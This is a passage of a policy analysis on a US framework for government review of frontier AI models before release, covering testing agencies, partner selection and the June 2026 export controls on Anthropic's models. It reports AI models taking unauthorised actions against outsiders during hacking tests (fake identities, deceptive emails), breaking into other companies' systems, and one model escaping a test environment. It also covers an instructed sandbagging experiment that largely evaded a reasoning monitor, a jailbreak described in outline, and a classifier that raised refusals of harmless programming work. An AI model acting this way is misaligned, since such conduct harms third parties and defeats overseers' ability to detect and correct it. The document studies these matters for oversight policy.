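The sources also said that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan took this to mean that the company's own staff might have to restrict their use of the model while the government examined it. The phrase could equally refer to government employees, and that reading fits the order better. The order's protections are conditions on the government's access, and limiting which officials can reach a model is a standard way to reduce insider risk. The order contains no request or requirement that a company stop using its own model. If Nolan's reading is right, the framework is much more burdensome than it appears from the order, because developers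 rely on their newest models for programming and research.

If the government loses a developer's model, the order itself gives the developer no right to sue, so any remedy would have to come from a contract or another law. Wilson Sonsini advised companies to examine the available safeguards before they take part.

These terms protect the model, but testers also have to keep it from harming outsiders. In July, according to Nolan's newsletter, Britain's AI Security Institute found that two models had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its hacking tests. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The actions included creating fake identities on the software platform GitHub and sending deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off important safeguards. It said the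 actions came from a few connected behaviours rather than 19 separate incidents, and it began building new network controls and real-time monitoring.

American officials could face the same problem, since they also need to test models with reduced safeguards. A high-security environment would help if it cut the model off from the internet, but the August accounts describe that environment only as a way to control who can reach the model.

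### What a review close to launch can find

Officials at the August meeting encouraged companies to share models as close to public release as possible instead of early versions, according to people familiar with the discussions who spoke to Axios. A model can change a great deal in its last weeks of training, so results from an early version may not apply to the one that people will use. With a late version, testers can also attack the finished safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An outside tester can check a figure like that only once the developer has finished training the model to refuse.

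Thirty days is long by the standards of outside testing. Some evaluators have had less than a week with a model before release, or no time at all, while others have had more than 20 working days. A 30-day window that opened on September 1, 2026 would contain 21 working days.

Individual tests can fit easily into that time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model was asked to break into a widely used, hardened browser by finding previously unknown flaws. Experts supervised for safety but gave no advice. Astra succeeded after 29 hours against a version that turned out to lack some of the normal protections, then needed 12 more hours to adapt its attack to the official release. It also found a way to gain higher privileges on a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

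But a single test can be misleading. Irregular, a security company that also tested Astra, found that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, although OpenAI's own experts had seen one. OpenAI had run the model at very high effort with up to 64 subagents, or helper copies working in parallel, which may explain some of the difference.

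Britain's AI Security Institute ran short of time when testing Astra. It examined how easily people could monitor the model's reasoning, but could not complete the tests in which Astra worked as an agent. It warned that the lack of time had reduced the depth of its analysis. Bearman likewise said outside evaluators had struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies gave them.

A capable model could also deliberately do badly on a test, a behaviour called sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do this on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told the model to avoid detection, a monitor that read only its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors, but nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that tried to sandbag in secret.

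This experiment shows why a review should cover more than the finished model. A developer that has tested many earlier versions might notice an unexpected drop in performance, but an official who sees only the last version, without the earlier results, has nothing to compare it with. OpenAI had to tell Astra to sandbag, so the experiment doesn't show that the model hides its abilities in ordinary tests.

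Late review also leaves little time to act on the findings. A developer can tighten a filter or restrict a feature in days, but retraining a model may take much longer. Bearman wanted the framework to state how companies would respond to findings before passing a model on. The August accounts don't mention such a term.

### Models that companies use before release

By the time the government receives a nearly finished model, the company's staff may have been using it for months. Joe O'Brien of IAPS pointed out that developers first use their most capable models internally and may never release some of them. A company might hold a model back because it considers the model too easy to misuse, or because it wants to keep the model for speeding up its own AI research. O'Brien wanted the NSA to assess internally used models whether or not the company planned to release them.

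The order only partly allows for this. A developer can ask whether a model "under development" is covered, so it can approach the government early. But the 30-day access window depends on a planned release to partners, so it never begins for a model that the company intends to keep to itself. The preference for models close to launch narrows the review further.

OpenAI's handling of Astra shows why the earlier period matters. Astra was the first model the company rated "Critical" for hacking, the highest level in the Preparedness Framework, its rules for managing severe risks. At that level, the framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI encrypted saved versions of the model, restricted who could use them, and monitored all its tool use with a system that could alert staff to stop its work. The company also tested the model's behaviour before making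 it widely available to employees, and paused internal work that didn't meet the new requirements.

After the Hugging Face incident in July, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training, including some for Astra, for two weeks. It held back certain larger runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted the main one on August 28, six days before Astra's release. OpenAI therefore considered some training too risky to continue without better controls. A government review limited to models ready for launch would come too late to check whether those controls worked.

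There are arguments against reviewing models earlier. The government would see more of a company's secrets and have more models to examine, and its testers might spend weeks on a version that the developer then changes or abandons. Developers also already have strong reasons to prevent an accident on their premises. A sensible compromise would be for the government to ask about internal safeguards early and save full testing for models near release. Even if Nolan is right that the framework limits the company's own staff, that limit would apply only during the review, not in the months before it.

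### The missing process for reporting incidents

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July included an unreleased one. The breach exposed a gap in the framework because a model had harmed another company before any release date was relevant. OpenAI had no federal procedure to follow for deciding what the public should learn and when.

The final framework has no process for public reporting, according to sources who spoke to Axios in September. The sources did not say whether companies had to notify the government privately, so the framework may contain a confidential procedure. A White House official replied only that the government was still working with industry to implement the framework.

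The lack of rules for AI incidents extends beyond the framework. Congress has passed no law defining an AI incident or specifying how companies should report one, who should investigate, or how long the investigation should take. According to Axios, state laws do not cover what happened at Hugging Face, and the industry has no formal process of its own. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators, though those reports don't necessarily become public.

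If companies choose whether to disclose incidents, outsiders have no way to learn about the ones they keep quiet. It could be argued that incidents have no place in the framework, since the order asked for a review before release and did not mention reporting, and OpenAI published a detailed account without a rule that required it. Nolan reported that in early August Meta became the third major developer, after OpenAI and Anthropic, to disclose that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during safety testing. A contractor's mistake had given Meta's model internet access. Three such disclosures in a few weeks suggest that the problem is not limited to one company.

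OpenAI had turned off its normal safeguards as part of its testing procedure when the Hugging Face incident occurred, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The company believes that the safeguards it then used for customers would have prevented the breach. That is reassuring about the released product but less so about future tests, because developers and governments will again turn safeguards off to measure what a model can do. If officials knew how earlier tests had gone wrong, they could avoid the same mistakes in their own.

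### Choosing the trusted partners

In the example, the trusted partners receive the model on October 1. The order lets developers "collaborate with the Federal Government" to select these partners, with the aims of promoting secure innovation and protecting critical infrastructure. Partners that receive the model a month early can find and repair flaws before everyone else has a similar tool. CISA's separate duty to help hospitals, banks and utilities obtain covered models serves the same purpose.

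"Collaborate" leaves open who decides when the two sides disagree. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) describes the selection as an internal process of government agencies, but the order's text gives the developer a part in it. The order gives neither side a veto. In June, before the framework existed, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" for GPT-5.6, according to a report by The Information cited in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026).

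Early access won't help much unless the recipient can use it. Jam Kraprayoon of IAPS noted that hospitals and similar organisations have tight budgets and small security teams, so they need tools that fit their existing work, along with realistic testing and technical staff to install them. A colleague, Christopher Covino, suggested that the Department of Energy's national laboratories develop and test such tools with the operators of industrial systems. Wilson Sonsini warned that the government might also ask partners to disclose sensitive information and agree to continuing collaboration, which a large bank can manage more easily than a rural clinic.

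A small hospital also depends on software that it can't repair itself, so it might gain more if the companies that make its medical records system and network equipment received the model first. Project Glasswing began largely this way.

Developers already run their own versions of the partner stage, which give selected users more than earlier access. OpenAI's Daybreak programme offers approved defenders a setting with fewer restrictions, called Daybreak Blue. The OpenAI system card reports that Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a working demonstration of an exploit when its normal safeguards were on, and 92% with Daybreak Blue. Defenders use such demonstrations to confirm that a flaw is real and decide how urgently to fix it. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a separate test of advanced hacking tasks.

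Anthropic similarly releases one model in two forms. Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, and Anthropic first gave it to selected defenders and infrastructure providers through Glasswing. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* describes Glasswing as a programme run in collaboration with the US government. These arrangements continue after public release. The order refers only to "early access", so it's unclear whether officials would help choose who receives a less restricted version later.

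The government has not published criteria for selecting partners. De Mooy called the approved list "an industrial policy without accountability", since researchers and smaller companies would have little standing to negotiate a place on it. Even if officials act in good faith, early access to a model can give a bank or software company an advantage over its rivals, and a firm that officials leave out has no published rule to appeal to.

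De Mooy also wrote on August 5 that roughly 100 organisations had access. The article gives no source for that number and doesn't identify the model or programme, so it shouldn't be read as the number of partners under the framework. It also differs from the number of participants in Glasswing, which was about 200 after the programme expanded in June.

The July talks were supposed to clarify who could use the models abroad, but Axios reported in August that it was still unclear whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner. In September, Axios's sources listed access to the models among the unresolved questions.

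Astra's system card, which OpenAI published on the day of release, includes results from Britain's AI Security Institute, so an allied government still had early access to at least one model after the framework was complete. The order doesn't define "trusted partner" closely enough to tell whether the institute is one. If it is, the order's sequence would put the American review before the institute's tests, but if testers are a separate category, a developer can give them access at any time.

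### GPT-6 Astra and other releases since August

GPT-6 Astra is the only model for which there is public evidence of a government review since August. Altman confirmed the review in an interview for *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (Axios, 2026). He called it "a productive process" and said it was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it." OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the government had not asked for any changes, according to *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026).

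These statements are better evidence than most of what is known about the framework because senior executives made them on the record. But both men had an interest in presenting the review as smooth, and neither gave its dates, identified the agencies involved, or said whether the NSA had found Astra to be covered. OpenAI's "Critical" rating is based on the company's own rules and doesn't show how the model scored on the classified benchmark.

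The known dates are consistent with a full 30-day access window. Officials presented the framework to companies on August 4, 30 days before OpenAI gave Astra to its first outside organisations on September 3. On August 7, a White House official said that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about its plan to delay the model, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), so the two sides were in contact about Astra by early August. But OpenAI attributed the delay to its own work on safeguards, and the review could have been much shorter than 30 days.

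Brockman's remark is also hard to interpret. The government may have tested Astra thoroughly and found the safeguards sufficient, which is plausible because OpenAI had spent weeks strengthening them. It may equally have had too little time or expertise to find anything. Outsiders can't tell which without a published result. OpenAI's safety update of September 1 and its *Safety overview* (2026) of September 3 describe the company's tests and safeguards but don't mention a government review.

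Astra's release followed the order's sequence, but much faster than in the example. A limited set of organisations received it on September 3, and OpenAI said in *GPT-6 Astra* that paying ChatGPT users and software developers would get it "over the coming days". Glasswing's first partners had eight weeks, in which they found 10,000 serious flaws. A few days would give a hospital or utility almost no head start. OpenAI instead relied on keeping Astra's most advanced hacking abilities from ordinary users, and planned to give access first to a small group of testers and then to more defenders through Daybreak Blue.

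The evidence for Anthropic's models is weaker. After the government restricted Fable 5 in June, Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* that it was strengthening its work with the US government on new pre-release testing. It released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on September 1, according to its *System Card* (2026). The earlier commitment makes a review of those models plausible but doesn't prove that one took place under the framework. It is also unclear whether Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra went through the review.

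## Which agencies do the testing

The order names no agency to examine a model during the access window, and OpenAI's executives did not say which agencies had reviewed GPT-6 Astra. In May, the intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department had competed for that work.

### The contest before the order

The National Cyber Director's office proposed a large AI evaluation centre within the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. According to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*, Commerce officials objected that companies would be less willing to cooperate with intelligence agencies than with a civilian standards body, and that other countries would regard the testing as weaponised. The dispute, which people involved called a "knife fight", also included a third group of aides who were sympathetic to the industry and wanted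 as little regulation as possible.

The Next Web also reported that CAISI's staff were told to take down the announcement of their new testing agreements but were not told why. The outlet's claim that the May draft of the order would have given CAISI a formal mandate is doubtful, because the leaked draft gave NIST, CAISI's parent body, only a part in the consultations.

In Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026), Representative Jim Himes of Connecticut, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" to deny the NSA the most capable hacking tools. He also said that the Commerce Department should have a role and that the whole government should be looking at what the models could do.

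### How the order divided the work

The signed order gave the main decision to an intelligence agency, though it did not create a centre under the Director of National Intelligence. The NSA Director determines the threshold for coverage and, as most readers understand the text, which models meet it. The agencies only have to consult NIST, which limits the Commerce Department to giving advice. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a June overview from a group that places technologists in federal jobs, notes that the National Cyber Director's office reportedly led much of the drafting. That office had wanted intelligence officials to run the tests.

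The three agencies in charge are not equally able to test a model. CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all of its senior career officials, according to *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. The White House has proposed cutting CISA's budget by a further $700 million. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, found that CISA still had no access to Mythos Preview weeks after its release. The Treasury knows the threats to banks but has little experience with AI. The NSA escaped steep cuts but lost leaders in a political purge last year, according to the Brennan Center.

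| Body | Part in section 3 | Capacity for testing |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Helps build the benchmark; its Director sets the threshold | Deep cyber expertise and classified facilities |
| CISA | Helps build the benchmark | About a third of its staff gone |
| Treasury | Helps build the benchmark | Security experience mainly in finance |
| NIST, including CAISI | Consulted | Agreements with developers; tests for cyber and biological risks |
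| Energy Department laboratories | None | Classified facilities and weapons expertise |

The NSA is probably the only one of the three that could test a frontier model's hacking skills without much outside help, but Horizon cites reporting that the NSA's AI Security Center works with CAISI on evaluations. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* relayed a report that CAISI would play a "crucial" part in the voluntary standards then under negotiation. Joint reviews by several agencies therefore seem likely, but no official has publicly explained how the agencies divide the work.

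### The halt to CAISI's public reports

On June 9, a week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while agencies implemented the order. The Journal's unnamed sources said National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of those officials. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the report, adds that the pause came amid growing concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons.

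That concern is a good reason to withhold a working attack or the details of a dangerous experiment, but a weaker one to withhold overall scores, from which an attacker learns little beyond which model is best. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal only that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort". Some officials complained that the order had assigned a new group to do what CAISI was already doing. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing the results inside the government.

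Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, questioned the halt in a June 26 letter to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd praised the NSA's expertise and did not ask for changes to the order, but he wanted CAISI to work alongside the NSA and to publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that other researchers build on open findings and that American businesses need to know about security flaws in Chinese models before they adopt them.

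Both evaluations Budd cites are of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They are examples of what the public stood to lose. Even before June, CAISI had published little about the unreleased American models it tested, and NIST's May announcement gave only the number of evaluations.

### What CAISI has published since June

CAISI's next known evaluation, the joint assessment of Kimi K3 with Britain's AI Security Institute, appeared on July 23, six weeks after the Journal's report. The agencies were still writing the framework, so officials had either made an exception for the Chinese model or relaxed the instruction. The assessment's written findings compare Kimi K3 with the leading American models but give the American results as averages, without naming the models.

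The assessment also covered less than CAISI's earlier work on Chinese models. Representative Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about this on August 13. Khanna (2026) noted that under the administration's own AI Action Plan, CAISI was supposed to study Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results as appropriate. CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing those findings. He asked why officials had blocked its reports and requested an answer by September 1.

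In the autumn the unit was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the president's preferred term for AI. On October 28, the company Scale AI published a chemistry test it had developed with CAISSI. On November 24, CAISSI released NIST's draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for public comment. "Uplift" is the help a model gives people beyond what they could already do.

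CAISSI has resumed publishing some of its work, including an assessment of at least one Chinese model, Kimi K3, and draft guidance in November on how to run tests. The guidance is no substitute for test results, however, and CAISSI is not known to have published an evaluation of any American model submitted for review under the framework. The Associated Press wrote on November 8 that the unit had stopped publishing its research, which was too sweeping given the Kimi K3 assessment and is now out of date because of the guidance.

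The unit has also lacked stable leadership. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after Burns took charge in April. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and Axios reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would fill in. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, found that the post was still vacant in November. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear this will let politics influence the unit's findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money.

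The unit needs the money because Congress gives it $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. Transformer also counts a loan, for a total of about $15 million this year, and puts the British budget at almost six times that. Both comparisons imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

### The NSA's interest in "all the models"

On August 27, almost four weeks after officials finished the framework, NSA deputy director Tim Kosiba told a conference in Maryland that the agency wanted "access to all the models". He said the agency was having many conversations with frontier developers, but did not name them or say whether any had handed over an unreleased model.

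Section 3 of the order is much narrower, covering only models with advanced hacking abilities, and only if their developers agree. Kosiba may have had more than section 3 in mind, because the June memorandum on national security told intelligence agencies to obtain the most advanced models for their own use. DiMolfetta points out that "access" could mean using a model through the company's service, running a copy on government computers, or receiving it to test the security of classified networks.

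Current and former officials told The New York Times that the NSA was already trying out Mythos, both to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. When a developer gives the NSA an early model, the examiner is therefore also a potential customer, with its own reasons to value the abilities it is supposed to check for danger.

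### Military or civilian testers

The best argument for having the NSA test models is that it knows how real attacks work. Its director oversees the security of classified and military networks and also leads US Cyber Command, which conducts military operations in cyberspace. British testers could not tell from their early simulations whether Mythos Preview would defeat strong defences. People who attack and defend well-protected networks for a living are better placed to judge. The NSA also has intelligence on foreign hackers, so it can work out whether a model offers an adversary anything new. It can do this work in secure facilities, without revealing which techniques worry its staff most.

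The NSA's mix of duties is also the main argument against it. Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* says the agency's cybersecurity directorate works on both intelligence collection and cyberdefence. If a model under review finds an unknown flaw in a popular product, the NSA could tell the vendor, or it could keep quiet, which could help it spy on a foreign government. Foreign customers might reasonably ask which it chose. Commerce's fear that companies would refuse to cooperate looks less well founded so far, since OpenAI agreed to a review of Astra. But OpenAI is a large company with strong reasons to stay on good terms with the government, so its agreement is weak evidence of what other companies will do.

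Outsiders would also struggle to check the NSA's work, much of which is secret. A civilian agency can normally publish more, but the White House can easily stop it, as the June halt showed. Moving the tests to CAISSI would not make them transparent unless the unit also had some protection from such instructions.

The need for hacking expertise doesn't rule out a civilian lead either. Britain's AI Security Institute is a civilian body, and both governments relied on one of its simulated networks, The Last Ones, to assess Kimi K3. The institute has close ties to the intelligence world. Transformer reports that it appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, as interim director. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both list weaknesses that the British institute found, but none from CAISI. The American testers may have reported findings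 in private, but the British institute has had far more visible influence.

Representative Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who criticised the framework's secrecy, has backed a stronger civilian agency. A bill she drafted with Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would authorise $100 million for CAISI, take it out of NIST but keep it within the Commerce Department, and have it license and oversee independent auditors of AI models. Someone could support that bill and still want to leave classified hacking tests to the NSA, and Trahan is not known to have called for removing the NSA from the review.

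The Federation of American Scientists would keep the NSA in charge but require better evidence. It wants federally funded research centres to check the assessments. These centres work under contracts with the Department of War, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government. The Federation also wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions they perform. A hospital or software company could then see why it had or hadn't qualified.

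The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations by developers or by vendors they choose. That is a fair complaint about much of the industry, but it overlooks the British government's tests. The proposed clearinghouse would accredit and fund outside evaluators so that they would not have to please the companies they test.

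### Dangers other than hacking

The choice of agency also affects which dangers get attention. The classified benchmark measures only hacking, whereas CAISI's mandate includes biological weapons and other threats to national security. IFP expects AI to keep improving in biology and in automating AI research, and sees CAISI as a way for the government to prepare for those changes. According to Horizon, Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, thinks biology will soon have its own "Mythos moment", but many others are sceptical.

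The chemistry test, DualChem, suggests what a wider review could examine. It has 600 questions on subjects such as designing molecules and making compounds, where the same method could produce something useful or something harmful. The government chose chemistry as the first subject. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly on average. The best model answered about 67% correctly. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. The researchers had expected more refusals when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

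Scale sells testing services, so it would benefit if the government wanted more of them. Correct answers also don't show that a beginner could make a weapon. To measure that, researchers would have to compare what people can do with and without a model's help. The hardest parts of making a weapon may also be laboratory work.

Order 14409 gives the Energy Department no part in the review, though its national laboratories could do some of this testing. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia have classified facilities and specialists in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In mid-2025, Kratsios named the Energy Department, the Department of War and the intelligence agencies as possible places to assess how AI affects the risks from these weapons.

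The benchmark is even less suited to testing for loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes. A cyber test is relevant because hacking skill makes such an event more dangerous, but the test measures what a model can do rather than what it tends to do unprompted. In the July assessment, testers told Kimi K3 to attack. In August, according to Khanna's letter, the same model escaped from a test environment and reached the open internet. The researcher who reported the escape said that Kimi K3 would follow a goal "by any means necessary". To find that tendency before release, testers would have to give a model ordinary tasks, with opportunities to cheat or break out, and watch what it did.

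## How the government held back Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in June 2026

The agencies had until August 1 to finish the benchmark and the framework, but Anthropic and OpenAI had new models ready in June. The government held back both companies' models before it had agreed on any procedure for doing so. It sent Anthropic a legal order three days after the company launched its model, and it asked OpenAI before launch to limit its model's release.

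### The letter to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on June 9. Fable 5, the public version, passed questions about hacking and biology to another model, Opus 4.8 (Fortune, 2026).

At 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report based on a copy of the letter.

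Export rules count people as foreign persons if they are neither citizens nor permanent residents, even if they live in the United States. The order therefore covered a Canadian engineer working for Anthropic in San Francisco as well as a customer in Paris. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so the company switched off both models for everyone that evening. American customers lost access although the letter did not forbid them to use the models. Anthropic's other models stayed online.

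### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which lets Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tell a single company that it needs a licence for exports that previously didn't require one. The letter is private and takes effect immediately, without the draft and public comments that normally come before a new rule. BIS had sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

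The letter relied on two provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and the department's regulations let BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two new steps in the department's reasoning: treating an AI model itself as controlled technology, where an earlier rule had covered only model weights, and treating remote use of the model as an export.

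The second step is harder to defend. Fable 5's users send questions over the internet and get answers, but never receive the weights or the code. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

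Commerce could reply that access to a model amounts to a transfer of the technology, because a foreign company can copy the model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this reply would probably fail. A skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, but the regulations don't treat giving the finished program to a foreigner inside the United States as an export.

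Another theory is that the model's answers are the controlled technology if they contain information someone needs to develop or use restricted items, such as tools for cyberattacks. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thought this arguable and called the legal authority plausible overall, but he was writing on June 15, a day before Bloomberg published the letter. The letter restricts the models as a whole and doesn't name any controlled item that their answers might help someone make. The Harvard essay, written with access to the letter, called the legal backing "novel and uncertain".

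The order was also much broader than its stated grounds justified. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But it found no precedent for using a provision about particular countries to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide. The department's case is strongest for Anthropic employees who handle the weights directly and weakest for ordinary customers, who made up most of the people affected.

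On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked the federal district court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's powers under the statute. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later.

### The jailbreak that Amazon reported

Lutnick's letter gave no reason for the restrictions. Unnamed officials and David Sacks later gave the administration's explanation. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards. Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had used a workaround to unlock the more advanced model's full hacking abilities (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Sacks said this made a cyber weapon operable.

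Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, described something much smaller. The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence. As it understood the technique, a user asked Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. After reviewing Amazon's report, Anthropic added on June 30 that the model had in one case also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic then gave the same work to other models, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit.

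Anthropic had an interest in this result, but the claim is specific, and anyone with Amazon's report could check it. The officials who made the larger claim to Fox Business offered no test results. The public evidence suggests that the jailbreak gave users little they could not get elsewhere. It does not show whether a determined attacker could have extended the jailbreak to more dangerous tasks. Anthropic had acknowledged at launch that no safeguard was likely to resist every jailbreak.

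Government testing before the launch had not prevented the dispute. Anthropic said that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped to attack Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. None had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. A narrow one appeared within three days of release. An access window of 30 days would have the same problem, because far more people can look for jailbreaks after a release than before it.

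The two sides also disagree about what happened on June 12. A senior official accused Anthropic of "recklessness" and said the company had claimed that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and out of reach. A source close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The source said officials gave no details in their first call and asked only that the company take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. Sacks said they had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that it refused. The source said the company had never refused to fix anything. In both accounts, officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the model before they ordered it to. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted such requests.

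Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave the fullest official defence of the letter at a House hearing in July. He said it was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call". When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, but didn't describe what it had found. According to S&P Global (2026), he also said that an is-informed letter did not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

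Four House members from both parties had already questioned that procedure in a June 18 letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act requires for identifying emerging technologies, whether it had assessed other models by the same standard, and who would decide when to restore access.

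### How the controls ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on June 15, and the two sides then talked daily. On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list had more than 100 American companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

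The less restricted and more dangerous model came back first because the government could choose who received it. Fable 5 remained under the original order. Lutnick also kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), which cites the letter.

A third letter, dated June 30, removed the licence requirement for both models. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter's main sentence, which contains no conditions. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over access to Mythos 5 for the rest of its Glasswing partners, including those abroad. Officials therefore kept some influence over that model after the legal restriction ended.

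By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also meant that Fable 5 would refuse harmless programming requests more often. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Their reported view of the old safeguards is hard to reconcile with the government's order, which the government had justified by saying those safeguards were weak.

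Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, provide staff and computing power for government tests, and report significant jailbreaks quickly. Officials had no agreed scale in June for judging how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic began to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Under the proposal, a jailbreak's severity depends on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could discover it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure.

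### OpenAI's limited preview

On Wednesday, June 24, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company would first release GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to, according to two people who spoke to The Information. Axios's *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a source who said the request came from two White House bodies, the National Cyber Director's office and the science and technology policy office. Altman also spoke that day to Lutnick, who reportedly wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

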